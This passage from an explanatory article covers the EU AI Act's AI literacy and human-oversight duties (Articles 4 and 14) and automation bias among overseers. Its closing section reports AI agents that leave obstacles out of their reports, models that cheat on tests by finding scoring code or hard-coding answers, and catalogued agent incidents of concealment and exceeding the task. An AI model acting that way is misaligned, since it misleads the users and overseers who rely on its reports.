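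The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) replaced this wording. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy". They must still consider what their staff already know and how they will use the system, but under the new text they need not guarantee any specific level of literacy for any individual.

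The European Parliament and Council say that the stricter duty did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular. They now give public bodies more of the work. The European Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply, and the board of national representatives that coordinates the Act must recommend common objectives. The change is defensible because employers could hardly prove that their staff had a "sufficient" level of AI literacy when nobody knew how to measure it.

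The old wording of Article 4 did not oblige employers to measure what their staff knew about AI either, as the European Commission's *AI literacy questions and answers* explained before the amendment. But employers did have to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy, which gave them a reason to find out whether their courses worked, and that reason is now weaker.

The Bundesnetzagentur still recommends that employers keep records of their training and evaluate it regularly. It warns that a lack of AI literacy may count as a breach of an organisation's duty of care, especially if it leads to harm. An attendance list might help an employer show that it took measures, but it would not show whether anyone learned to catch errors.

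### Article 14: overseers who "remain aware"

Stricter rules apply to high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, credit scoring or criminal proceedings, and AI safety components in certain products. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, interpret and override its output, and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. The legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first time an EU law has named a cognitive bias.

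The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page shows no changes to the article's wording, but the Omnibus postponed its application. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for sensitive uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems on the market by then will be exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

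Neither Article 4 nor Article 14 requires proof that the people who oversee an AI system catch its errors. Article 4 expressly sets no level. Article 14 comes closer because it mentions detecting anomalies, but it only requires providers to make detection possible and sets no hit rate or test.

Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the part about automation bias as a duty to inform, which a paragraph in the manual could satisfy. Judging by the experiments with short warnings, such a paragraph would help only sometimes. They argue that because the article demands effective oversight, providers should have to check whether their measures actually made overseers aware of the bias. If courts accept this interpretation, some form of testing may become necessary, but the article does not explicitly require it.

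Responsibility is also split awkwardly between the provider, which controls the screen and the instructions, and the employer, which controls the workload, the training and the time available for each decision. All of these can affect automation bias. Article 26 requires employers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think it plausible that employers share the duty to make overseers aware of it.

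Enforcing the duty would be hard. One wrong approval rarely proves automation bias, because an attentive person might have made the same mistake. For some decisions, people may not agree on what counts as an error. Suppose a hiring system invites four of ten men and three of ten women to interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is too low if the provider has set a minimum of 80%. An overseer who approves the list may have relied too much on the system, or may have looked at the candidates and judged the result fair.

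Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could look for signs of inattention such as very quick approvals. Such checks would miss people who examine all the evidence and still follow a wrong output, as some did in the Berlin experiments. A record of how the same overseers handled planted errors would be better evidence, because it would cover many decisions with known answers.

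Such a record would need to include false alarms. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that Article 14 mentions only the bias towards accepting output, so providers may have an incentive to design systems that make overseers reject too much. Overseers would then catch more errors just by objecting more readily, but they would also reject more correct decisions, harming employers and the people those decisions favoured, such as job applicants.

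Article 14 does prescribe one direct check. At least two competent people must separately verify a match from certain biometric identification systems before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for policing and border control. Separate verification is important because working in pairs did not help people in Skitka's experiments.

### Failures that the courses leave out

Most of the course material covers answers that a person can read and check. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, can also fail without leaving a visible error in the result.

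An AI agent's report may leave out an obstacle that blocked the work. For example, an accountant might ask an agent to reconcile twelve bank accounts when one statement is missing. The agent could use last month's balance for that account and report that the job is finished. The accountant would find no false item in the report, however carefully she read it. To discover the omission, she would have to ask for all twelve statements or read the agent's record of what it did.

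AI models can also cheat, a word that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses without necessarily implying an intention to deceive. AISI says models have searched for the code that would score their work, looked up existing solutions online and hard-coded answers to programming tasks. All five OpenAI and Anthropic models that it examined in a set of cybersecurity tests tried to get around the rules, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had a cheating rate of 14.1%, though rates may differ in office work.

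A hard-coded answer is correct for the cases in the test but may be wrong for others. Programmers normally get quick feedback from their tests, but here it misleads them. The false cheque has the same effect because it makes the totals agree, which is the first thing a busy reviewer checks. AISI warns that cheating could mislead users when success is hard to verify, as it is in much office work.

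*Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and showed some element of deception, such as concealing its actions. The list does not show how common such cases are, but it suggests that a reviewer needs evidence other than the agent's own summary of what it did.

None of the four outlines describes an exercise on unreported obstacles or cheating. Komissarov includes delegating tasks to an agent among the ways of using AI, and one of his students happened to receive code that ran but gave wrong results. A trainer could create this kind of failure deliberately by removing a file the agent needs and giving learners a summary that does not mention the missing file. In other runs, the agent would have every file and complete the work, so learners who always suspected a problem would raise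 false alarms.

Clearer instructions to the agent may prevent some of these failures more cheaply than training. An employer could tell the agent to report anything that blocked its work, then plant obstacles and count how many its staff still miss.
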